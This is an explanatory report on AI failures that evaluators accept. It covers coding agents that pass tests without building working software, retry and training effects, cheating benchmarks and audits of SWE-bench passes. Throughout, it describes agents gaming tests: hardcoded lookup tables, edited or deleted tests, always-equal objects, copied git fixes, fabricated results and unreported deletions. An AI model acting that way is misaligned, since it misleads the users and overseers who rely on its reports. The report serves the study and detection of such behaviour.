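# AI failures that pass evaluation

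## What it means for a failure to pass evaluation

An AI system's failure passes evaluation when the test, judge or user in a position to catch it approves the output instead. For example, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and revise code with little human help, could build thirty pieces of software, including a compiler for the programming language C. The agents could see one set of tests and run their programs against it as they worked. In one attempt at the compiler, OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the results in a table 2,900 lines long. Its program recognised each test program and printed the stored result instead of compiling the code. It passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the held-out tests, which the agent could not see while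 it worked.

The evaluator is whatever decides that an output is acceptable. For the compiler it was a test suite. It can also be a person who rates answers, a user who reads a reply and carries on, or another AI model acting as a judge. A false pass is an output that the evaluator accepts even though the output does not do what somebody wanted.

False passes are possible because evaluators measure something narrower than what people want. A developer may want a compiler that handles any C program, but the tests cover a finite list of them. Zhao and colleagues point out that agents now produce more code than any developer can review, which leaves the test suite as the only oversight. Parts of what the user wants can also be lost before anyone writes a test. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a user's prompt as an incomplete copy of the user's intention, because it omits requirements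 nobody stated, constraints everybody assumed, and options the user had already ruled out. An agent can follow such a prompt exactly and still build the wrong thing. Researchers use the term reward hacking for scoring well by exploiting a gap between what an evaluator measures and what people want.

Developers normally improve a system by observing a failure, finding its cause, changing the system and testing again. Every later step depends on observing the failure. Suppose a system produces 100 failures and the evaluator accepts 10 of them. The developers see the other 90, repair them all, and find no failures when they test again. The 10 accepted failures remain, except for any that the repairs happened to remove too. How often that happens is disputed.

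### Miss rate and false-pass share

An output can be right or wrong, and the evaluator can accept or reject it. Let w be the share of outputs that are wrong, m the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator accepts, and r the share of right outputs that it rejects. The four possible outcomes then make up these shares of all outputs:

| | Evaluator accepts | Evaluator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | True pass: (1 − w)(1 − r) | False rejection: (1 − w)r |
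| **Output is wrong** | False pass: wm | Caught failure: w(1 − m) |

Two different rates describe how bad the false passes are, and studies often report only one of them. The miss rate is m: of all failures, the share the evaluator accepts. The false-pass share answers the question that matters to somebody holding an accepted output, namely how likely it is to be wrong:

false-pass share = wm / (wm + (1 − w)(1 − r))

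An evaluator that misses a quarter of all failures and never rejects a right answer has m = 0.25 and r = 0. If 20% of outputs are wrong, false passes are 5% of all outputs and true passes are 80%, so about 6% of accepted outputs are wrong. If 80% of outputs are wrong, false passes and true passes are each 20% of all outputs, so half of the accepted outputs are wrong. The evaluator's error rates are the same in both cases, but its passes are less trustworthy on harder tasks because more of the outputs are wrong and fewer are right.

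The effect is probably larger with AI judges. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. On harder problems the judges recognised fewer of the right answers but were not consistently better or worse at spotting wrong ones. So r rises with difficulty, and m does not fall to compensate. If r is 0.3 in the example where 80% of outputs are wrong, the false-pass share rises from 50% to 59%.

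Confusing the miss rate with the false-pass share can reverse a finding, and the two are easy to confuse because the literature calls both the "false positive rate". Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied short programming exercises, using the original tests as the evaluator and a much larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. Among programs that passed the original tests, those by weaker models were more often wrong. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, used data from the same exercises and reported that the false positive rate rises with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but the figure is the miss rate, whereas Stroebl and colleagues measured the false-pass share.

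A stronger model's errors can be harder to catch even though its accepted answers deserve more trust. In a hypothetical example, a weak model gets 90% of its answers wrong and the tests miss 2% of those errors, while a strong model gets 10% wrong and the tests miss 30%. If the tests accept every correct answer, about 15% of the weak model's accepted answers are wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's. The strong model's accepted answers are more reliable because it makes far fewer errors to begin with.

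An evaluator's miss rate depends on which model's work it is checking. Zhou and colleagues found that judges detect the errors of weak models more easily than those of strong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a case in which a judge working without an answer key caught 68% of errors from a weak model, but only 17% as the model under test grew stronger. A miss rate measured on an older model may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate for a newer one.

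An overall error rate is even less informative, because it combines false passes with false rejections. Gupta and Joshi report results for two evaluators on the same set of mathematics problems. A program that compared final answers by fixed rules rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. An AI judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Test suites, like this AI judge, mostly err towards acceptance. This bias can be extreme when a model checks its own work. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models answered questions about medical images and then reviewed their answers. The odds of a mistaken verdict were 56 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

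### Retrying until something passes

A common way to get better results from a language model is to retry until an evaluator accepts an attempt. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of being right, an 85% chance of being wrong and rejected, and a 5% chance of being wrong but accepted. This evaluator is good and catches 85 of every 90 failures. But a third of the attempts it accepts are wrong (5% out of 15%), so retrying until one is accepted gives a wrong result one time in three.

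More attempts do not help with that third. Iyengar gives the exact formula. If a is the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all, the chance of ending with a right answer after up to N attempts is

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As the number of attempts grows, the first factor, the share of accepted attempts that are right, stays constant, while the second, the chance that at least one attempt is accepted, approaches 1. With a = 0.10 and s = 0.15, one attempt succeeds 10% of the time, five attempts 37%, ten attempts 54%, and no number of attempts more than 67%. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) derived the same ceiling and compared it with actual retrying in 144 pairings of a model with a judge. The ceiling predicted the gains better with ten attempts than with three, as expected of a limit.

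Retrying still helps a lot here, raising the success rate from 10% to 67%, but it changes the kind of failure that remains. Without retries, 90% of attempts fail, and the evaluator flags nearly all of them, so somebody could repair them. With unlimited retries, only a third of results are wrong, but the evaluator has approved every one, so nobody sees the errors.

Whether more attempts are worthwhile depends on how much harm a false pass does. If a right answer is worth 1 and a false pass does more than 2 in harm, the example loses value on average and it is better not to try. Stroebl and colleagues ran this calculation on real programming exercises. When a false pass did four times as much harm as a right program did good, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models they plotted, even if computing was free. Easy exercises yield a passing program in the first few attempts,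 so a program that passes later is usually for a hard exercise, where a false pass is more likely.

Adding AI judges helps less than it seems to, because they often miss the same errors. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of them were accepted as correct by at least six of eight AI judges. Majority voting amplifies whichever verdict is already more common. Taking the majority verdict of nine calls instead of one slightly raised the acceptance of wrong answers, from 51% to 53%, but lowered it on a set of graduate-level science questions.

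Selection can also discard the better product. In the search that ended with the lookup table, Codex had earlier written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search software kept the lookup table because it selected programs by their scores on the visible tests.

### Training on what passed

Retrying affects one result at a time, but training on accepted outputs changes the model that produces them. In reinforcement learning, training makes a model's high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can come from an automatic check, such as a test suite. For qualities that no program can check, developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. Because asking people about every answer would cost too much, developers train a second model, the reward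 model, to predict these preferences and score outputs during training. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes how developers can repeat the process, collecting new comparisons as the model improves. In the version that *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out, the predicted chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. An answer's truth affects its score only to the extent that people prefer true answers.

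One widely used training procedure reinforces a wrong answer that passes evaluation as strongly as a right answer to the same prompt. Gupta and Joshi describe how the procedure samples a group of answers to one prompt, scores each 1 or 0, subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. The result determines whether training makes each answer more or less likely, and how strongly. In a group of 20 attempts with the proportions of the retry example (2 right, 1 wrong but accepted, 17 rejected), the average score is 0.15. Each rejected attempt receives about −0.42, while the two right attempts and the false pass each receive about +2.38.

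How far this goes depends on whether the model can learn to produce false passes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes an experiment in which it did. A small language model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the evaluator checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint whose last two digits were right and whose earlier digits were wrong, so copying the hint earned full marks. The researchers first trained the model on equal parts correct and copied answers. After twenty rounds of reinforcement learning, the evaluator accepted 99.4% of its answers, but only 2.2% were correct. They designed the task to make the shortcut easy, so the figures show what can happen but don't estimate how often it does. In simpler simulations by the same researchers, correctness improved with training when one in ten accepted answers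 was initially a false pass, but fell from the start when half were.

Some evaluator errors do much less damage than others. Gupta and Joshi separate random errors from errors tied to a feature the model can reproduce. In one experiment they cite, researchers reversed the scores on 40% of the training questions, and the model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, against 76% with correct scores. In another, the evaluator wrongly rewarded any answer containing the word "python", and accuracy was 0.6%, against 85.6% with correct scores. In an intermediate case, tests for simple programs passed some incorrect ones, which raised the training score, but these false passes did not become more common over 800 steps. A high miss rate may therefore be tolerable when the misses have no recognisable pattern, but even a low rate is a concern when they do.

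### Evaluation blindness

Moya and colleagues also asked whether somebody watching such a training run could tell that it was going wrong. They compared a case in which every accepted answer is right with one in which some accepted answers are wrong. The evaluator gives the same scores in both, so training proceeds identically and leaves identical records. No monitor that relies on the record alone can tell the two cases apart, even with more data from the same evaluator. This is nearly true by definition, but it means that developers would see a smooth, rising score in either case. Information from outside the evaluator can distinguish them. When the researchers used the true labels of a quarter of the accepted answers to correct the training, the final model was right 95.2% of the time.

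In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) calls a measurement blind to a class of failures if, while the system is failing in that way, the measurement returns values indistinguishable from those of a working system and no other check in place raises an alarm. "Measurement" here covers training scores, benchmarks, production monitoring and human review. Bajaj calls the blindness structural when no use of the available signals could have revealed the failure, and incidental when a known check would have revealed it but nobody had put that check in place.

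One legal case that Bajaj discusses is an example of incidental blindness. In 2023 a New York lawyer filed a brief citing six court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The citations looked real, and the lawyer's review did not catch them, though a search of a legal database would have. Bajaj's example of structural blindness is a bug in training software that was found only when somebody compared the code with a published specification. That specification existed all along, so the line between the two kinds depends on what counts as an available signal. Still, fixing incidental blindness requires adding a check that people already know how to build, while fixing structural blindness requires a new source of information. Bajaj notes that the expected time to detection is infinite as long as the set of checks stays the same. People find blind failures when they add a check, read the outputs directly,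 or can no longer overlook the harm further down the line.

### Why an evaluator accepts a wrong output

The simplest cause of a false pass is an honest mistake that the evaluator happens not to check for. Stroebl and colleagues read ten programs that passed the original tests and failed the larger set. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. The original tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers. Another program could not handle an empty list. Larger projects can fail in the same way. Zhao and colleagues found that some agents given a database task wrote separate code for each type of query. Each piece passed its own test, but the pieces could not work together. One such program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones, with no sign that the agent was trying to deceive anyone.

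The lookup-table compiler is a case of exploitation because its success depends on the particular tests it faces and it contains no attempt at the task. A gap between visible and held-out test results isn't enough to distinguish exploitation from honest error, although Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap the "reward hacking gap". *Countdown-Code* (2026) applies a stricter standard, using an AI monitor that reads each program and counts it as cheating only if it copies specific values from the visible tests or returns fixed answers that would not work elsewhere. The cheating rate covers only programs that passed the visible tests. Otherwise, a model that failed every test would have a cheating rate of zero through incompetence rather than honesty.

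Held-out tests can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a check of programs that passed a benchmark's original tests but failed its extended ones, which found that only about half of the programs were really wrong. The tests sometimes disagree because the task description doesn't specify, for instance, whether an empty list should produce an empty answer or an error message.

In other cases the evaluator works as designed but prefers the wrong thing. If raters like an answer because it agrees with them, the rating accurately reflects their preference, but the answer may still be false. Telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests is usually called sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* studies one form of it, in which a model agrees with a false claim implied by the user's question. Raters' preference for agreement seems to be real but modest. *From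 Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines three collections of human ratings and finds that the answers people chose were somewhat more validating on average. However, ties were common, the effect varied in size between collections, and the largest margins often came where agreement was appropriate.

Different causes need different repairs. More thorough tests can catch honest errors and can close a loophole once somebody has found it. They can't fix a wrong criterion, because a more accurate judge only applies it more accurately. In a study by Gupta and Joshi, AI judges scored a model's medical answers against a written list of requirements. With a weak judge, the undeserved share of the credit that the model gained in training rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend. Yet when other judges compared the answers without the list, they still preferred the base model's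 answers on 78.4% of prompts.

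## Coding agents that pass the tests without building the program

Researchers can measure false passes more directly in programming than in most fields, because they can write a second set of tests and hide it from the agent. Zhao and colleagues did this in SpecBench, the set of 30 tasks in which an agent produced the lookup-table compiler. The smallest task, a parser for the common text format JSON, takes about 1,500 lines of code. The largest, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware), takes about 110,000.

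The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checks one feature. For a database, separate tests check that the program can join two tables, collect rows into groups, and filter those groups. The held-out tests combine features, for example in a single query that does all three. The specification already requires such combinations to work, and for each task the researchers have a reference program that passes both sets of tests. A program that meets the specification should therefore do about equally well on both. SpecBench measures how far it falls short of that:

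gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

The researchers ran three coding agents about 2,000 times in all: Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenCode, an open-source agent that works with models from many companies. Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones with each of three methods the researchers used to search for better versions of a program.

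Larger programs had larger gaps. Zhao and colleagues measured the gap that only one run in ten exceeded and found that it grew by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size (27 in their detailed analysis). Size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation, but the worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. The researchers attribute the growth to interactions between features, because the number of possible interactions rises faster than the number of features. Ten features form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, and a test suite that checks each feature separately covers none of these pairs.

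Weaker models had larger gaps between their visible and held-out test scores than stronger models did. The visible scores were almost the same, so nearly all of the difference came from the held-out tests. A developer who switched to a cheaper, weaker model would see the same passing test report but get a worse program.

Neither more work by the agent nor more tests reliably closed the gap. In an earlier version of the study, agents tried to speed up programs for graphics chips. The visible score improved without a gain in real performance in 26% of cases after 10 steps and in 58% after 100. When SpecBench added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler rose by 25 points, as the agent struggled to meet conflicting demands on tightly connected code. Extra tests seem to help when the agent could have built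 the right thing but had not been prompted to.

### Stored answers and features that fail together

The lookup-table compiler recognised each test program by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the program's text. Renaming one variable in a test program would probably have exposed the trick, because it would have changed the hash.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare in SpecBench. Far more often, features that worked individually failed when combined. In the database that passed every visible test, for example, the grouping code could not find columns that a join had brought in from another table. A query that joined employees to their departments and then grouped them by a department column therefore failed. An agent can produce such a program without trying to cheat, by fixing one failing test after another. But as with the lookup table, the user still gets a faulty program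 with a nearly perfect test report.

Human supervision does not rule this out either. Zhao and colleagues also tested Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human guidance. Its developer had checked it against more than 900 valid programs that compiler makers use for testing, and it passed them all. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs, which a compiler should reject and which the developer's 900 tests had not covered. For instance, it accepted a function call with too many arguments and a command to exit a loop when there was no loop.

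In this case the gap reveals more about the original test suite than about the model. The held-out tests can have the same weakness, since they are also a finite list. A program with no gap has passed every combination Zhao and colleagues thought to test, but it may still fail on something they didn't test.

### Tests that no honest program can pass

Because the SpecBench gap mixes cheating with incomplete work, it cannot show how often agents cheat. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) removed this ambiguity in *ImpossibleBench* by making the tests contradict the specification. They took tasks from two existing benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (short competition-style problems) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software projects). In some tasks they changed one expected answer, for example to 3 where the specification implied 2. In others they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They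 told the agents to follow the specification and leave the tests alone, which makes a correct program fail, so any program that passes must have cheated.

OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the short problems with one changed answer, it passed only 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests. Others obeyed the ban on editing but used other methods, such as returning an object that compares as equal to anything, or counting how often the test had called a function and giving a different answer the second time.

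More capable models generally cheated more on ImpossibleBench, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. This is compatible with the SpecBench finding that weaker models did worse. The SpecBench gap grows when a model cannot make the parts of a program work together, while an ImpossibleBench score rises only when a model finds a cheat that works, which takes skill.

How often agents cheated depended heavily on their instructions and working conditions. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% of the time when the prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty test. On SWE-bench, a similar change lowered its rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting agents stop and flag a task for a human had a larger effect there, lowering GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and that of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, from 49% to 12%. Claude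 Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful cheating, but it also lowered agents' scores on the original, solvable tasks because they lost useful feedback.

### Held-out tests, AI judges and file checks

Agents in ordinary use mostly face tasks they could solve honestly. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) argue in *EVILGENIE* that cheating on these tasks is a greater worry than cheating on tasks with no honest solution. They also point out that a developer might well want an agent to correct a wrong test, unless the instructions explicitly forbid it. Their benchmark uses 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, nearly all solvable. Agents work in a folder where they can read and edit the tests, and the researchers compare several ways of detecting cheating.

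The held-out tests raised false alarms and also missed cases. Fourteen programs passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Seven of them contained a cheat, such as answers copied from the test file. Three used a shortcut that suited the test data without solving the problem in general. The other four were honest attempts, of which three were too slow and one mishandled an unusual input. Three more programs, all by Claude Code, used the same kind of shortcut but passed every test, because the held-out tests came from the same unrepresentative collection as the visible ones.

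Detecting edits to the test files was even less useful. On the well-specified problems, it flagged only Google's Gemini CLI, which deleted the test files in five runs and changed the test script in one. Its program passed the original tests in all six runs, and the deletions appear to have been cleanup. This check also cannot detect an agent that writes the expected answers into its own program, because doing so leaves the test files untouched.

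GPT-5, used as a judge, did best. Given the problem and the finished program, it raised one false alarm and missed no known cheat on the 145 well-specified problems. Whenever it classified a program that passed only the visible tests as legitimate, it was right, so held-out tests added little to what it had already found. On the nine problems whose tests were wrong or too strict, it missed two cheats because it did not have the tests, and a program written to match a wrong test looked like an honest error.

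This ranking rests on only 12 confirmed cases of cheating. People reviewed the programs that at least one method had flagged and spot-checked some of the others, so a cheat that escaped every method would usually have counted as honest work. The task also suited a judge, since a competition program is short enough to read in full. Zhong and colleagues found that AI monitors caught 86–89% of cheating attempts on short problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. Held-out tests also catch failures that a judge looking for cheats has little reason to flag, such as a database whose features fail when used together. This result therefore does not justify dropping held-out tests for programs the size of those in SpecBench.

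*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in its tasks and automatically records whether an agent takes one, so it doesn't need a judge. This method reliably counts how often agents take the planted shortcuts, but it can miss shortcuts that agents invent themselves.

### Reasoning training and difficulty

Much of the evidence on why agents cheat concerns reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers and is rewarded for good results. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, one model was made by giving the other reasoning training.

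The researchers gave the models eight kinds of task, three involving coding. In one, an agent had to complete several small assignments, but the file describing one of them was empty. A script checked only that every assignment had an answer in the right format. An honest agent would have reported that the file was empty. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the researchers tested alongside the four pairs, read the script and then summarised an article that did not exist.

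The trained model cheated more often than the earlier model in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was in a pair whose earlier model had already learned from written reasoning. Across the pairs, cheating rose by an average of 301% on the coding tasks and 43% on the others, perhaps because reasoning training has relied heavily on programming problems. Part of the rise is probably due to greater ability, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough into the harder tasks to cheat. The researchers could not tell whether the models had been rewarded for cheating in training or had picked up a style of reasoning that leads to it.

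*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that all had honest solutions. It found a larger difference between two DeepSeek models built from the same base: V3 cheated in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%. DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on worked examples and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero's higher rate could therefore come from the reinforcement learning, from the lack of worked examples that might have prevented cheating, or both. The four pairs are better evidence about reasoning training itself, although the difference is in the same direction in both studies.

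In one run, R1-Zero used its evaluator to work out which parts of a task it could skip. The task was to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. The agent read the checking script and found that it looked for certain numbers in a report and for a model file, but never opened the file. It invented plausible numbers, saved an empty file, and passed. In its written reasoning, it said it was prioritizing a valid submission because time was short. Among models that show their reasoning, 72% of cheating runs contained an explicit justification like this. A monitor that reads the reasoning would have no such justification to detect in the other 28%.

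Some shortcuts produce the correct output, so a test of the output cannot catch them. In another run, o3 was supposed to search a large log file for certain records. Instead, it found an index that the scoring software used and copied the records from there. An agent that copies a reference solution would escape such a test for the same reason.

Task difficulty, like training, affects how often models cheat. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, with more data and tighter limits, and left the available shortcuts unchanged. Cheating rose in all 13 models, and o3's rate went from 11.8% to 19.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which had never cheated on the standard versions, cheated in 1.8% and 1.2% of runs on the hard ones. Those two increases are too small to be conclusive on their own, but the pattern across the models is clear. When Thaman linked tasks into chains, cheating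 jumped when the chains reached five tasks, and the fifth step was the first whose result the agent could not check itself.

Thaman closed off shortcuts by restricting access to files, protecting the scoring software and verifying each step separately. The average cheating rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before (82.8%, compared with 83.2%). Thaman treats both cheating rates as lower bounds because they were measured with fixed rules for spotting known kinds of cheating, which could have missed new kinds.

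### Cheating rates in 2025 and 2026

METR is a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do unaided. Its *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) reported that the leading models of the time changed tests and scoring code, often successfully, even though METR had designed its tasks to resist cheating. According to Gabor and colleagues, METR found that o3 cheated in 30.4% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7% on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. METR later found cheating in 18 of 789 GPT-5 runs (2.3%) across the two sets.

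The most useful comparison of current models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports results for more models.

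| Model | Runs with cheating | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | Gray Swan |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | InternetUA |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | InternetUA |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | Gray Swan |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | InternetUA |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | Faisal |

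The range is wide enough that a developer's choice of model clearly matters, and reinforcement learning evidently does not always lead to frequent cheating. But Gray Swan also counts behaviour other than faking test results. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. An evaluator that checked only the free space would wrongly pass the agent, but deleting the file is a different behaviour from storing answers to tests.

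The low rates at the top of the table also apply only to Gray Swan's scenarios. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks in the same year. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Such a difference between sets of tasks is unsurprising given o3's results on RE-Bench and HCAST.

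### When agents see an accepted cheat

All these rates describe agents working alone. Agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's results, so they can copy a false pass. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a case among agents proving mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof. One agent found that it could make a conjecture trivially true by redefining its symbols without changing its text, and the checker accepted the proof. The platform added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for useful techniques found the fake proofs. Soon the checker had accepted the group's "solutions" to all 34 remaining problems.

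*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this kind of spread in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that a correct program would fail, and instructions not to cheat to pass it. Agents could submit a correct program anyway or report the fault. In the main team experiment, they could also read a record of their teammates' earlier programs, each marked accepted or rejected.

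Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% for a newer OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

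Agents might copy an accepted cheat because it seems permitted or because it shows them how to pass, and Vaid's results support both explanations. Even with no example to copy, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 that weren't told this. More agents also copied a cheat when it was marked accepted than when the identical cheat was marked rejected. But even when an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats in one experiment, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Catching a cheat therefore isn't enough to stop other agents from copying it if they can still read the code.

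Cheating could also spread through a large group. Vaid connected 256 agents in a network, planted one that always cheated, and let each agent see the work of six neighbours without showing whether it had been accepted. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the habit did not persist there. Vaid had supplied the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem contained a faulty test. The results therefore show how readily cheating spreads once it has started, but not how often it starts in practice.

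Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody objected. After one message naming the faulty test and the rule, 12 did, and after two messages, 2 did. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, warnings did far less, and 82% of agents cheated despite them.

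## Audits of coding runs that were scored as passes

Researchers designed SpecBench and ImpossibleBench to expose false passes, but most published scores come from benchmarks that weren't designed to do this. Finding false passes in those benchmarks requires examining the runs that passed. Two large audits did so in 2026. Scale AI, which builds benchmarks and sells training data, examined how agents had obtained their passes, while METR examined whether the code was good enough to use.

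Both audits used versions of SWE-bench. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from 2,294 issues (bug reports and feature requests) that the developers of 12 open-source Python projects had already resolved. An agent receives the text of an issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a patch (a set of changes to the code). The benchmark applies the patch and runs the project's own tests. At least one of these tests fails on the old code and passes with the developers' fix, and a median of 51 others check that the patch hasn't broken anything else. The agent does not see the tests that decide its score, and the patch must pass all of them. OpenAI later had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Scale AI built a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and 731 of the tasks are public, according to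 Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro Public*.

This design has two weaknesses. The developers wrote their tests to confirm one particular fix, so the tests can accept a wrong patch or reject a correct one that works differently. Each bug also already has a fix, which an agent may be able to find.

### How Scale AI classified passing runs

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, September 2026) reports on 3,810 passing runs by Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro. The researchers labelled each run legitimate, unearned or a violation. A pass is legitimate if the solution reflects the ability the task's designers wanted to test, and unearned if it does not. An unearned pass is also a violation if there is evidence that the agent deliberately exploited the evaluation. The unearned share of passes resembles the false-pass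 share, except that it includes correct work that the agent copied.

A pass counts as a violation only if it meets three conditions. The agent must have used a concrete mechanism, such as a way around the test or a deliberate misstatement. The agent must have chosen it knowingly, unless the act is deceptive in itself. And the mechanism must have affected the score or the submitted answer, or the agent must have intended it to.

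One run on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, met all three. The user had revealed the first six characters of the right answer. The agent put an invented constant into its calculation only because it made the result begin with those six characters.

In another run, an agent opened a web page that returned only the first few words of an article about works of art. It then claimed to have verified that a particular work was number 17 on the article's list. The benchmark accepted the answer. Luo and colleagues called this pass unearned but not a violation, because there was no evidence that the agent had made its false claims to exploit a weakness in the scoring. They gave the same label to a milder case, in which an agent wrote seven working tests but put them in a new file instead of the existing file named in the requirements.

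AI judges assigned the labels. A program first searched each run for possible evidence, such as commands that read the project's history, contact with outside websites, or use of files the scoring depended on. One judge then read the run and chose a label, and a second judge argued the opposite case. If the first judge called the pass legitimate, the second tried to show a violation without seeing the first verdict. If the first judge called it unearned, the second saw the reasoning and checked whether the evidence supported it. If the two judges disagreed, another model decided. This procedure changed the label in 7.9% of cases. A pass counted as legitimate unless a judge found evidence against it.

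### Violation rates on SWE-bench Pro

Luo and colleagues compared models from the same company on tasks that the models had all passed, with an exception for the newest models, which had passed fewer of them. They found these results on SWE-bench Pro:

| Model | Passed tasks compared | Violations | Other unearned passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 (24%) | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 (73%) | 0 |
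| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 (11%) | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2 (2%) | 29 (28%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 (68%) | 2 (2%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 (0%) | 4 (4%) |

Both companies' rates rose steeply and then fell. On the other four benchmarks, no model exceeded 13%. The violation column alone makes GPT-5.1 Codex look better than it was, because the model had only two violations but 29 other unearned passes.

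In most violations, the agent accessed a reference solution, usually through git, the program that projects use to record changes to their code. Some task environments still contained changes made after the bug report, including the fix, so an agent could find the fix in this history and copy it. Across all five benchmarks, Luo and colleagues counted 33 violations of this kind for Fable 5 and 7 for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, the number fell from 84 with GPT-5.6 Sol to 1 with GPT-6 Astra.

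Better training could explain the fall, but so could a change in the environment. Luo and colleagues used existing runs and did not equalise the conditions, so some models may have had access to project histories or the internet when others did not. An agent that cannot reach the answer will not copy it, even if it is inclined to. They therefore do not attribute the fall to better alignment.

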